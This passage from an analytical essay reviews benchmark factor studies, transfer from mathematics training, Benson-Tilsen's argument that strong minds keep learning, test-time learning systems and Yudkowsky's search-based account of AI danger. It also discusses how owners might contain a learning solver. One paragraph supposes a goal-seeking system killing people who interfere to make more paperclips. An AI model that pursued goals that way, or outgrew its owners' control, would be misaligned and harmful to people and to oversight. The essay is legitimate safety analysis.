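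Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors are real. They generate many sets of random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in nearly all of the random sets.

### One factor across many models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. In batteries of human tests, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance.

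*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used newer scores from the same leaderboard, which the company Artificial Analysis runs, so it does not independently confirm the first study. It analyzed the 96 entries that had scores on all twelve benchmarks on July 6, 2026. These entries cover 89 distinct models, because some are the same model at different settings for how long it reasons. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Its size was 9.53, while random data rarely exceeded 1.79. The second component's size was only 0.91, which random data often exceed.

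Zhu examined whether tests of paid work measure something that exam-like tests miss. Four of his twelve benchmarks imitate such work. One sets professional tasks, another has the model carry out jobs through a command line, and two test how it deals with customers while using tools. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long documents and following instructions. The four work benchmarks correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. They did not form a factor of their own, as they should have if practical work needed mostly separate skills.

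He then tried to predict each work benchmark from the other eleven. A plain average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the differences between models, and a prediction from three factors explained 81%. This small improvement was statistically reliable with the best-performing prediction methods, but with another family of methods the plain average did better. The scores therefore have some structure beyond the general factor, but a buyer who knows a model's other test scores can already guess fairly well how it will do at a job.

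This counts somewhat against Ngo's expectation that an AI good at answering questions would find practical tasks very hard without special training. The evidence is limited because AI companies now give their models a lot of that training.

Not every skill fits the pattern. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a three-by-three grid of patterns. The models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. People score about 81% on the pictures and 44% on a version written in symbols, while the models generally did better with text. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the general factor looks so dominant partly because most benchmarks consist of written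 questions.

### What else makes scores rise together

Across children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase as children grow up, not because bigger feet improve vocabulary. Similarly, when a company builds a new AI model, it usually adds computing power, legal text, code and mathematics problems all at once, so scores in law, coding and mathematics would rise together even if the three skills had nothing in common.

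Researchers can partly check this by comparing each model with others of its size or age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 4,395 publicly available models, most of them now old, and 19 sets of reasoning questions. For each set, he fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of weights, and measured how far each model was above or below the curve. If size fully explained why scores on different sets correlate, a model that beat the prediction on one set would be no more likely to beat it on another. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between sets from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the correlation but far from all.

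Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date, because companies rarely publish the size of their leading models. This lowered the first factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Parallel analysis still found one factor after the adjustment.

These adjustments can remove too little or too much. Two models of the same size may differ in data quality and training length, both of which would affect many skills at once. These differences could account for much of the 0.48 that remains in Kearns's data. But if models are gaining a general ability year by year, adjusting for release date removes part of what the researcher is trying to measure.

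Kearns went further and argued that the general factor is an illusion caused by size. In his ordinary factor analysis, one factor held 72% of the shared variance. In a new analysis that included size, three factors replaced it, with 41%, 36% and 14%. But the new analysis also transformed the scores, stretching the scale near the top so that an improvement from 95% to 99% counts for far more than one from 50% to 54%. When Kearns kept the transformation but left out size, the three largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore broke up the general factor, and adding size made almost no difference. A similar transformation had the opposite effect in Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share to 91.8%. The number of factors a researcher finds can depend on how the researcher scales the scores, which is a good reason not to treat a factor as a thing inside the AI model.

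Test scores can also correlate because the tests overlap. A coding benchmark that poses its problems in English also tests reading. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlap alone can produce a general factor. If each test draws equally on 100 small, unrelated skills, and any two tests share 70 of them, their scores will correlate at 0.7, as in the three-test example, even though no general ability exists. A developer could still improve the 30 skills that a mathematics test does not share with a law test without making the model better at law.

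The most serious difficulty is that these studies include only systems that can take all the tests, which limits them to general-purpose language models. AlphaFold is left out because it cannot answer a legal question, and any other narrow system would be left out too, however well it solved its own problem. A general factor among general-purpose models could therefore exist alongside many narrow systems that solve hard problems.

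The correlations do support the more modest claim that companies building leading models the usual way get skill at exams and skill at practical work together. If the scores had been unrelated, that would have cast serious doubt on Yudkowsky's view that training tends to find widely useful methods. The correlations are consistent with his view, but also with many others.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

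Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that skills that used to rise together have begun to separate as companies specialise. He collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the scores were missing. His main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores, or 77% after he removed the steady improvement over time.

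Every correlation he could calculate was positive. The paper reports 28 of them and in one place mistakenly attributes them to six benchmarks, which make only 15 pairs. The abstract gives eight benchmarks, which do make 28. Among the 15 pairs from the smaller set, one correlation, between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, is barely positive at 0.04.

The "fall" in the title is a decline over time in the share of variance that the first component explains. On four tests, that share was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among seven from mid-2024, and 64% among four released after September 2024, when reasoning models such as o1 appeared.

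Four models are too few to support such a conclusion. Krakauer shuffled the scores within each test to destroy any real connection between tests, and even with seven models, the first component of the shuffled scores reached 64% about one time in twenty. A figure of 64% from four models could therefore come from a strong general factor or from none. Krakauer calls the result for this period descriptive, and no second factor passed parallel analysis in any group large enough to check. He relies more on the first component's fall from 92% to 77% on five tests, but that compares one group of seven models with another.

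He also reports that once he removes the general factor, most pairs of tests correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another. Arithmetic alone would produce the same average without any such trade-off, because a model that scores above its own average in mathematics must score below it in some other subject. In the three-test example, removing the first component leaves every pair correlated at −0.5. With five equally related tests, the figure is −0.25, almost the same as Krakauer's.

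With the general factor removed, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still rise together (0.59), as do school arithmetic and coding (0.53). So smaller groups of skills may well exist, but there is little sign that the general factor is collapsing. One factor still dominates Zhu's sample, which is larger and runs to the middle of 2026, well into the period of reasoning models.

### Training a model on mathematics alone

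An experiment can avoid the problem of common causes. If researchers train a model only on mathematics and its coding improves, extra training in coding cannot explain the improvement.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over better than models trained to imitate worked solutions. But the models also differed in size and training data, so the team then compared the two training methods directly.

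They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-weight model that had only been pretrained, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's solutions, after the team removed those with wrong final answers. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The table gives average scores in per cent.

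| Tests | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning: science, coding, planning, medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense, spotting invented facts | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Both copies became much better at mathematics. The copy that learned by imitation lost more than half its score on the last group of tests. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, and its coding also got worse. The copy that learned by reinforcement learning held steady or improved on every test, although it was trained only on mathematics.

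Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves a model from where it started. In reinforcement learning a model practises on its own attempts, so training mostly strengthens things it already does. Imitation pulls it towards text that another model wrote. On mathematics problems, imitation shifted the network's internal activity more than twice as far as reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning mainly changed how readily the model used words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed how readily it used many words unrelated to the task.

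The spillover into other kinds of reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of it comes from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The imitation copy improved even more on that test. A model fresh from pretraining has had little practice answering questions, so it may score badly just because it does not give its answer in the expected form. If so, any training that teaches it to finish with a clear answer would raise its score. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning raised scores by 15 points in science, 11 in coding and 3 in medicine.

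Huan and colleagues summarise transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. They report about 80% for other reasoning tests, but the figure would be about 15% without the planning test.

### Gains that do not spread

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about reinforcement learning. They compared 18 open models trained this way with their earlier versions on 16 benchmarks. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19 in the others.

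Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own subject, while six improved outside it. A coding model with 7 billion weights gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere, but the 14-billion-weight version gained about 25 in both. Such large, opposite changes outside coding are hard to explain by what coding has in common with other subjects. They may have more to do with details of the training or with the way each model presents its answers.

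The team's own experiment is easier to interpret. They used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a small model on about 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on questions that depend on specialist knowledge. None made a statistically significant overall gain outside its own subject. The mathematics copy, for example, gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 elsewhere.

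That average combines the mathematics copy's gain in coding with its losses on questions about medicine, law and finance. The 18 existing models showed a similar pattern. Those trained only on mathematics gained 2 points in mathematics and nearly 5 in coding, and those trained only on code gained 9 in coding and 15 in mathematics. But models trained on either or both gained nothing on the knowledge questions.

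Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. Mathematics and code both follow definite steps under strict rules, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document. The need for legal knowledge probably matters too, because training a model to solve equations can make it reason more carefully but can't teach it what a statute says.

The copy trained on specialist knowledge improved at mathematics but became worse at specialist knowledge, which fits the team's account poorly. The team suggests that loosely structured reasoning includes the stricter kind, which would explain the improvement in mathematics but not the decline in specialist knowledge.

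The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they started with models that had different prior training. Huan and colleagues used a model fresh from pretraining, which had yet to gain most of its ability to answer questions. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues used a small model that had already learned to reason step by step from a stronger model, so its general reasoning habits had less room to improve. When they repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B, which lacked that preparation, the model gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere. The 1.41-point gain is small but statistically significant, although Hu and colleagues present it as another failure to generalise.

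### From puzzles to hard mathematics

Some of the best evidence that reasoning habits carry over comes from an experiment with logic puzzles. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained OLMo3, a 7-billion-weight model, on four kinds of puzzle, including one in which the player connects islands with the right number of bridges. This further training included no mathematics problems.

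The model was so bad at the puzzles that it produced almost nothing for reinforcement learning to reward. The team therefore first trained it to imitate correct solutions from a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning. After this training, they gave the model 32 attempts at each of 100 very hard olympiad-style mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

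The original model solved 16% of the problems. Training it to imitate puzzle solutions raised this to 23%, and ordinary reinforcement learning after that raised it to 29%. When the reinforcement learning gave an extra reward for unusual correct solutions, the model reached 36% instead of 29%. Each of these gains amounts to six or seven problems, so the whole rise from 16% to 36% is more trustworthy than any single part of it. The gains on other mathematics tests were smaller. On one set of 123 competition problems, the best version solved 49.6%, compared with 46.3% after imitation alone.

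To find out what had carried over, the team built a classifier that labels each passage of the model's reasoning by its purpose, such as calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis or going back after a mistake. On the hard mathematics problems, the original model produced fewer than three passages per attempt and hardly ever checked its work. After being trained to imitate puzzle solutions, it produced about twenty per attempt, including four checks and two hypotheses.

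Ordinary reinforcement learning then made the model calculate and check for longer without a break, and the longest such run in an attempt grew from 3.2 passages to 6.6 on average. The model also proposed hypotheses 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often, presumably because it had become good enough at the practice puzzles that it seldom needed a second idea. The reward for unusual solutions restored much of this flexibility, which seems to have helped when the first approach to a mathematics problem failed.

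This is close to the mechanism Yudkowsky described, in which training finds methods that work on many kinds of problem. Checking a step and abandoning a bad assumption are useful in both bridge puzzles and number theory. But puzzles and mathematics are similar, and the experiment did not test whether the same habits made the model better at negotiating or planning a business. It is also uncertain whether puzzles alone taught these habits, since the stronger model that wrote the solutions may have learned them partly from mathematics.

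### Adding abilities or drawing them out

Some researchers think reinforcement learning can give a language model new abilities. Others think it mostly makes the model more likely to use the better methods it already learned in pretraining. If the second view is right, improvement in a subject that the reinforcement learning didn't cover may show only that the model could already do better there.

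Maniparambil and colleagues used 32 attempts per problem to tell these possibilities apart. A model that already solves a problem on some attempts can raise its single-attempt score just by becoming more consistent. But if a model starts solving problems it previously failed on all 32 attempts, they argue, its limits have expanded. They contrast this with 2025 work by Yue and colleagues, which they describe as finding that training narrows the range of solutions a model tries.

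Thirty-two attempts are not enough to prove the point, however. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, because 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28. If training raises the chance per attempt to 5%, that figure rises to 81%. The test would show a large expansion in what the model can solve, even though the model could already solve the problem before training if given a few hundred attempts.

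Reinforcement learning also has difficulty creating an ability from nothing, because it can reward only what the model sometimes does. This is why the puzzle team had to begin with imitation. But reinforcement learning can still take a model far beyond its initial abilities. A model may learn to do an easy task reliably, use it as a step in a harder one, and receive rewards for combinations it would almost never have produced before. As Shulman calculated for chains of reasoning, a modest gain in reliability at each step can let a model routinely complete long arguments that it used to complete only rarely, by chance. At that point it matters little in practice whether training added the ability or drew it out, since the model can do something it effectively could not do before.

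The distinction matters for the claim that a solver must be general. Every model in these experiments had broad training before its narrow training began. Qwen3-14B-Base had been trained on an enormous variety of text, and Maniparambil and colleagues chose OLMo3 partly because it already had mathematical knowledge. They describe the gains as better searching and checking with that existing knowledge. In terms of Yudkowsky's red and blue cars, these models had been trained on cars of every colour before their narrow training on red ones.

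The experiments therefore can't show that training on one hard subject turns a narrow system into a broad one. To show that, researchers would need to start with a system that has almost no knowledge outside a field such as formal mathematics, train it to be very good at proofs, and then measure how quickly it learns unrelated subjects compared with a similar system that was never trained on proofs. Testing it on those subjects before and after the proof training would not be enough, because a system never trained on English would fail a law exam however intelligent it was.

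The tests and training experiments also provide little evidence about agency. Most of the tests consist of questions to answer, and none of the training experiments measured whether a model became more inclined to pursue goals over weeks or better at manipulating people. Ngo had proposed asking which skills would raise an AI's training score. For mathematics and puzzles, these seem to include checking, persisting with a calculation and sometimes being willing to start again. Such skills would help an AI carry out a plan, but an AI could have all of them without having any goal beyond finding the answer.

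For now, a company that wants an AI that is strong at mathematics has good reason to start from a model trained on a very wide range of text, because such models already exist and learn quickly. Its first solver will then be broad whether or not the problem required breadth. Yudkowsky's claim was about what ordinary methods produce by default, and the evidence supports it. But the breadth comes largely from the starting model, and a developer willing to accept slower progress could choose a different one.

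## Whether a mind that finds new ideas keeps growing while it works

The models in the mathematics and puzzle experiments improved only during training. On the continuation reading, a stronger AI would keep improving as people used it, so a solver could pass its safety tests and later grow into a successor.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023), a writer on AI alignment who posts as tsvibt, argued in *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity* that any very strong mind would behave like this. In plainer words than his, the argument goes:

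1. A highly capable mind became capable by gaining understanding.
2. A mind far more capable than all the minds around it cannot have copied most of its understanding from them, because they did not have it.
3. Something about that mind therefore generates understanding that is new to everyone.
4. Whatever carried the mind that far will probably carry it much further.
5. The source of its new understanding is hard to separate from its ordinary operation.
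6. The mind therefore keeps gaining understanding for as long as it operates.

He says only that the mind will "probably" go much further and that he "suspects" the separation is hard. He attributes the difficulty to our poor understanding of creativity, so engineers who understood it better might manage the separation.

One reader could not see why great capability implies a source of new understanding. Benson-Tilsen answered that when a mind comes to understand a great deal, there is probably a compact reason. That reason could be copying, but if copying can't explain the understanding, something else must. He added that he was assuming much greater capability requires much more understanding.

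An AI could break that assumption in several ways. It could think at a human level but a thousand times faster. It could learn from the writings of millions of people and apply a method from one field to a problem in another, though no single person knew both. Or it could rely on search. Benson-Tilsen's follow-up essay of March 2023 mentions a simple program that plays perfect chess by searching a vast number of possibilities. Such a program would beat every human but understand no more after a thousand games than it did before its first. The argument therefore applies to a solver only if its problem requires new understanding, and not just speed, wide reading or search.

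Raymond Arnold doubts that new concepts matter so much. In an exchange collected in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, he suggests that creativity is mostly combining concepts, which is one reason he thinks current methods may be general enough in principle. If he is right, today's AI may be closer to a strong mind than Benson-Tilsen believes. But stopping such a mind from growing would be no easier, because it would combine concepts in nearly all its ordinary work.

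### Distant and near sources of ideas

Benson-Tilsen calls the source of an idea its *ex quo*, Latin for "out of which", and distinguishes near sources from distant ones. When a chemist thinks of a new reaction, the near source is whatever was in her mind at that moment. The distant source is the evolution that produced human brains, and the development of her own brain lies in between. Human science could continue even if genetic evolution stopped, because the near source would remain.

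For a neural network, the distant source is the training procedure. The near source is the features the network has already learned, because they determine which small change will help next. For example, a network that can detect edges in a picture may need only a slight adjustment to detect corners. Benson-Tilsen thought that the networks of 2023 got almost all their new ideas from training. He said that a language model is a little creative within a single run, but keeps the result only very briefly. Developers could therefore stop any AI of that time from growing just by no longer adjusting its weights. This would not work on a network that had developed its own way of finding new ideas.

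### Why the near source may be hard to switch off

People could make a strong mind without knowing how it works, as with today's neural networks. Someone who bred animals for intelligence until they did science would not learn from the breeding how the animals did it, and would not know what to disable to make them stop. Sedatives or punishment can reduce a person's creativity, but only haphazardly.

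A strong mind would also have learned how to learn. Nobody knows how to write down a source of great creativity, so developers could only make a mind that finds one for itself. Its skills and its ways of acquiring new skills would then be mixed in the same network. In a later essay, *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen says human curiosity can arise in many regions of the mind. If an AI's curiosity were like that, engineers could not eliminate it by removing a single part. But an AI's curiosity might be easier to locate than a human's.

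Benson-Tilsen's main reason is that applying old knowledge to a new situation already takes some creativity. For example, chess players learn to bring their pieces into play early, but in a particular position the best move may block their own bishop to stop an important plan of their opponent's. They have to work out how the general rule applies there. This is routine in chess, but he thinks the same kind of work makes up a large part of having new ideas.

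He finds a similar pattern in the origin of writing. A scribe who has no sign for a word can borrow the sign for another word that sounds like it, much as drawings of a bee and a leaf can stand for "belief". Each borrowing solves only the small problem of recording one piece of speech. Over time, such borrowings added up to new scripts that recorded sounds. It is hard to say when the scribes were just using existing signs and when they were inventing new ones.

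A mind could in principle do this work and then forget it, so that nothing accumulated. Benson-Tilsen thought this would be a delicate and probably unnatural way to divide a mind.

### Networks that throw their reasoning away

A commenter replied that neural networks already have this division, since a language model's weights stay the same however much it reasons. If developers achieved the division without trying, it can't be very delicate or unnatural.

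Benson-Tilsen agreed that language models can do well on such tasks, but he thought they skip something that people have to do to perform them and that is crucial to human intelligence. This is hard to check, because he didn't specify what the models skip, and by his own account their answers can be just as good. His view does suggest that the difference should eventually appear as failures on problems that nobody can solve without a new idea.

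Another objection was that developers can stop training a network while it goes on working. The commenter took Benson-Tilsen to be treating this as evidence that networks would never become strong minds, and compared it to freezing human evolution and concluding that humans had never been on the way to becoming smarter. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was not his view. He said that if training ever produces a strong mind, it will do so by finding a network with its own process for working out how to work things out. Much of the network's newest ability would come from that process, so pausing training would not stop the process. He added that he would be surprised if the network designs he knew of developed one.

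Under his reply, ordinary chatbots don't count as evidence against the argument, but the argument now covers only systems with a strong near source of ideas. The owner of a solver would need to know whether very hard problems require such a source.

Other commenters expected developers to add long-term memory because it would be so useful. They also saw a reason for caution, since a memory can fill up with errors and odd habits.

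### Learning while solving a problem

By 2026 researchers had built systems that learn from their own attempts at an unsolved problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with fixed weights to a student who can never take in the new ideas behind an assignment. The paper's system, TTT-Discover, therefore keeps training the model on the problem it is trying to solve, a method called test-time training.

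One of their problems comes from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size, and subtract every number in one group from every number in the other. The problem asks how few times the most common difference can occur. For large n, the answer is close to a constant times n. Nobody knows the constant exactly, but a good construction proves an upper limit on it.

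TTT-Discover makes 512 attempts at a time, scores them and adjusts the model's weights. It does this 50 times for about $500, often starting from one of its better earlier solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore counts each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is the attempt's score and a larger β favours the best attempts more strongly. If β is 3, an attempt that scores 2 counts about twenty times as much as one that scores 1, because e³ ≈ 20.

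The system proved that Erdős's constant is at most 0.380876. The best human result was 0.380927, and an earlier AI system with fixed model weights reached 0.380924. Yuksekgonul and colleagues regard the further-trained model as only a means to the solution, so it does not have to improve at anything else, and its owner can delete it afterwards.

In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same search procedure but left the model's weights unchanged and had it keep notes. At regular intervals, the model writes down practical lessons from its failures and successes. It also describes the ideas behind changes that raised a program's score and groups similar ideas. Later, it picks ideas that might improve a particular program and works out how to apply them. Half of the new attempts follow these suggestions,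 while the other half use only the practical lessons.

The table lists the best results from a model of about 120 billion weights. The other two problems are inequalities about combining a function with itself.

| Problem | Better result | Neither method | Training the weights | Keeping notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem | Lower | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
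| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |

Notes beat weight training on all five mathematical problems in the study and needed only about a sixth of the computation. But the margins are small, and Liu and colleagues took the weight-training results from the original papers instead of rerunning that method. In one comparison using a smaller model, weight training did slightly worse than using neither method (0.9469 against 0.9474, where higher is better), so luck probably explains some of the differences. A safer conclusion is that notes can do about as well as weight training on problems like these.

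Benson-Tilsen was therefore right that a system can keep learning after its weights stop changing. The results also suggest that learning can be necessary for a discovery. On Erdős's problem, both kinds of learning beat the human record of 0.380927, but the version with neither fell just short of it. Even that version had some memory, since it kept its earlier programs and built on them.

On the other hand, Liu and colleagues could easily separate the learning from the rest of the system by removing the notes and leaving the model and the search unchanged. What the system learned was also narrow, since a note about constructing better functions for Erdős's problem is unlikely to help anyone negotiate a contract.

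### Keeping knowledge from one task to the next

A system that carries knowledge between tasks is closer to what Benson-Tilsen described. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) presents one that writes software tools while it works through a series of science problems and keeps the useful tools for later, without training its weights. One version starts with no tools, and another adapts an existing collection to a new field.

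The system gets one point for each problem it solves. At each problem, it also loses λ points for every tool in its library. If λ is 0.01, keeping a tool for 100 problems lowers the score by one point, so the tool is worth keeping only if it leads to more than one extra solution. The penalty is meant to keep the library efficient, but developers could use a similar one to limit how much a solver accumulates.

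In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights saved what it learned from verdicts on its work and from later corrections. Using Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in an unchanging library. Memory also enabled it to solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The agent improved through use, but it relied on outside feedback.

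Adding knowledge to a model's weights has a different problem, which is that new training can overwrite what the model already knows (catastrophic forgetting). *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models twenty facts one after another and tested whether they could still use the earlier ones. Sometimes a model no longer behaved as if it knew a fact, but the probabilities it assigned to words still showed a trace of the fact.

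A system that learns by updating its weights can lose old knowledge as it gains new knowledge, which may partly limit its growth. Forgetting is not a reliable safety measure, though, because a model may retain knowledge that its answers no longer reveal. To undo what a solver has learned, its owner would do better to restore a saved copy of the original weights and delete its notes.

### Whether going far means going further

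Even if a mind can't work without learning, it might learn less and less. Suppose it has made ten discoveries. If each took one day, the next ten should take another ten days. But if the first took one day and each later one took twice as long as the last, all ten took 1,023 days and the eleventh will take another 1,024. So the number of discoveries alone doesn't show how much further the mind will go.

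Benson-Tilsen's argument depends on new discoveries not becoming harder much faster than the mind becomes better at making them. In his March essay, he writes that such a mind generates novelty "as-yet-inexhaustibly", so the novelty might still run out. In his favour, some discoveries make later ones easier, as calculus did for physics. It would also be a strange coincidence if a mind that had found enough new ideas to surpass every human ran out of them just beyond that point.

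The Erdős results show how small the gains on a single problem can become. TTT-Discover and the note-keeping system together improved the human record by less than 0.02%. Gains were larger in a competition to speed up a calculation on graphics chips, where TTT-Discover cut the best human time from 4,531 to 2,198 microseconds on one chip, but by only 15% on a newer one.

These figures reflect the problems more than the AI. Erdős's constant is a fixed number, so nobody can lower the limit forever, and a mind that had reached the constant could turn to something else. To find out whether the mind itself was slowing down, researchers would have to give it new problems of similar difficulty and record how long each took.

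Benson-Tilsen has since set a demanding standard of this kind for AI's contribution to AI research. He asks whether AI's help keeps growing without limit and extends to all parts of the work, including really new ideas. He does not seem to think current systems are about to meet this standard. He argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that AGI is not extremely likely to arrive within ten years.

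### What GPT-6 Astra's two scores show

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out how each game works and what counts as winning, so a model can't do well without learning while it plays. The score depends on how few moves the model needs compared with people.

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model can see and keep from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came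 from a harness, not the model* points out that the model's weights were the same in both tests.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show the same pattern.

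This supports Benson-Tilsen's view that a mind's work is hard to separate from its learning. Astra played much worse when the harness let it keep less of what it worked out during a game, even though what it had learned in training was unchanged.

But retained reasoning may not be the main cause. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% with OpenAI's context management. If that setting turns off private reasoning, there was little reasoning to retain, and most of the improvement probably came from a better record of the game.

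Astra could keep notes in both tests, so the gap also doesn't compare learning with no learning. It wrote some notes in a shorthand it made up while playing, recording where objects were and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. This is much like Benson-Tilsen's example of a programmer who writes new functions that use earlier ones, but Astra built a separate set of tools for each game.

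Neither score measures whether playing one game makes Astra better at the next. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praised how efficiently it learns to handle new environments. That is learning within a game, whereas the kind of mind Benson-Tilsen described would also become better at learning. Researchers could test for this by comparing a copy that had kept its notes from a hundred games with a fresh copy. The benchmark also provides little evidence about finding ideas that are new to everyone, since people can solve all the games.

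The owner of a solver can decide how long the solver keeps what it learns. If it works on many short problems, the owner can erase its notes after each one and lose little. But if a problem takes a year of accumulated insight, erasing the notes in March would throw away the work of January and February. The harder the problem, the more learning the owner may have to allow before getting an answer. The danger depends largely on whether the solver is learning only about the problem or also getting better at other things.

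## Whether solving hard problems requires pursuing goals

A solver that keeps learning is more worrying if it also has goals. An AI could know enough about computers and people to do great harm and still never do any, because it aims only to answer the question it was given. Many plans for a safe solver rely on this. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen doubted that such plans would work for very hard problems, because they thought solving those problems already involves pursuing goals.

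### Problem solving as a search for results

In his conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky described the dangerous part of intelligence as a search over possible actions. A model predicts the result of each action, a score ranks the results, and the search looks for an action whose predicted result scores high. A route planner, for example, searches over routes, predicts how long each one takes, and gives shorter times higher scores.

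The search can be spread over time and across different places. In Yudkowsky's example of a cat catching a mouse, much of the cat's brain may just look up a response to what the cat sees, without comparing alternatives. But evolution and the cat's earlier successes and failures shaped those responses, so they all tend towards catching the mouse. Someone who inspected the brain one cell at a time might find no search at all. But the mouse can run in many directions and the cat still catches it, which is evidence of a search.

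Yudkowsky also imagined a time machine with no mind that produces whatever instructions will lead to the most paperclips. It would be as dangerous as an AI that wanted paperclips, because killing anyone who might interfere would lead to more paperclips. He concluded that the danger comes from searching effectively for results, whatever does the searching.

This description covers almost any problem. Finding a number whose square is 49, for example, is a search in which the actions are guesses and the score is highest when the guess squared is 49. So solving a problem means pursuing a goal, almost by definition. How dangerous that is depends on what the actions can affect and which results count toward the score.

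### How a proof sets subgoals

Suppose an AI has to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every positive whole number n. It might replace this goal with two subgoals. The first is to show that the statement is true for n = 1, and the second is to show that going from any n to n + 1 changes n³ − n by a multiple of 6.

The first is easy, because 1³ − 1 = 0, and 0 is a multiple of 6. For the second, the AI calculates the change, which is 3n² + 3n. It tries dividing by 6 and gets n²/2 + n/2, which isn't obviously a whole number. This is an obstacle, so it goes back and rewrites the change as 3n(n + 1). Now it only has to show that n(n + 1) is even, a subgoal that nobody gave it. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so the proof is complete.

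Even this short proof involves choosing steps for their expected results and getting around an obstacle. Mathematicians who use Lean call the statements they still have to prove "goals", and Lean lists them after every step. A simple score could count the remaining goals, but a good prover must sometimes lengthen the list temporarily, as it did when it split the original goal in two.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that mathematics involves pursuing goals. But every outcome in this example is a state of the proof, and the prover would not act on the world even if its power were about to be cut off.

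### From proofs to the world

Imagine the prover runs out of memory halfway through a much harder proof. A mathematician would ask for a bigger computer, but the prover can't, because its only actions are proof steps. It also has no model of computers or their owners, so it could not predict what asking would achieve. Even if it could ask and had such a model, it would need a goal that made a bigger computer worth getting, and it would have to keep that goal while it waited for an answer.

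A general-purpose language model already has some of what the prover lacks. It was trained on a great deal of text about computers and people, and engineers often let it run programs and send messages. When such a model works on a proof, the main difference between it and an agent acting in the world may be its goal.

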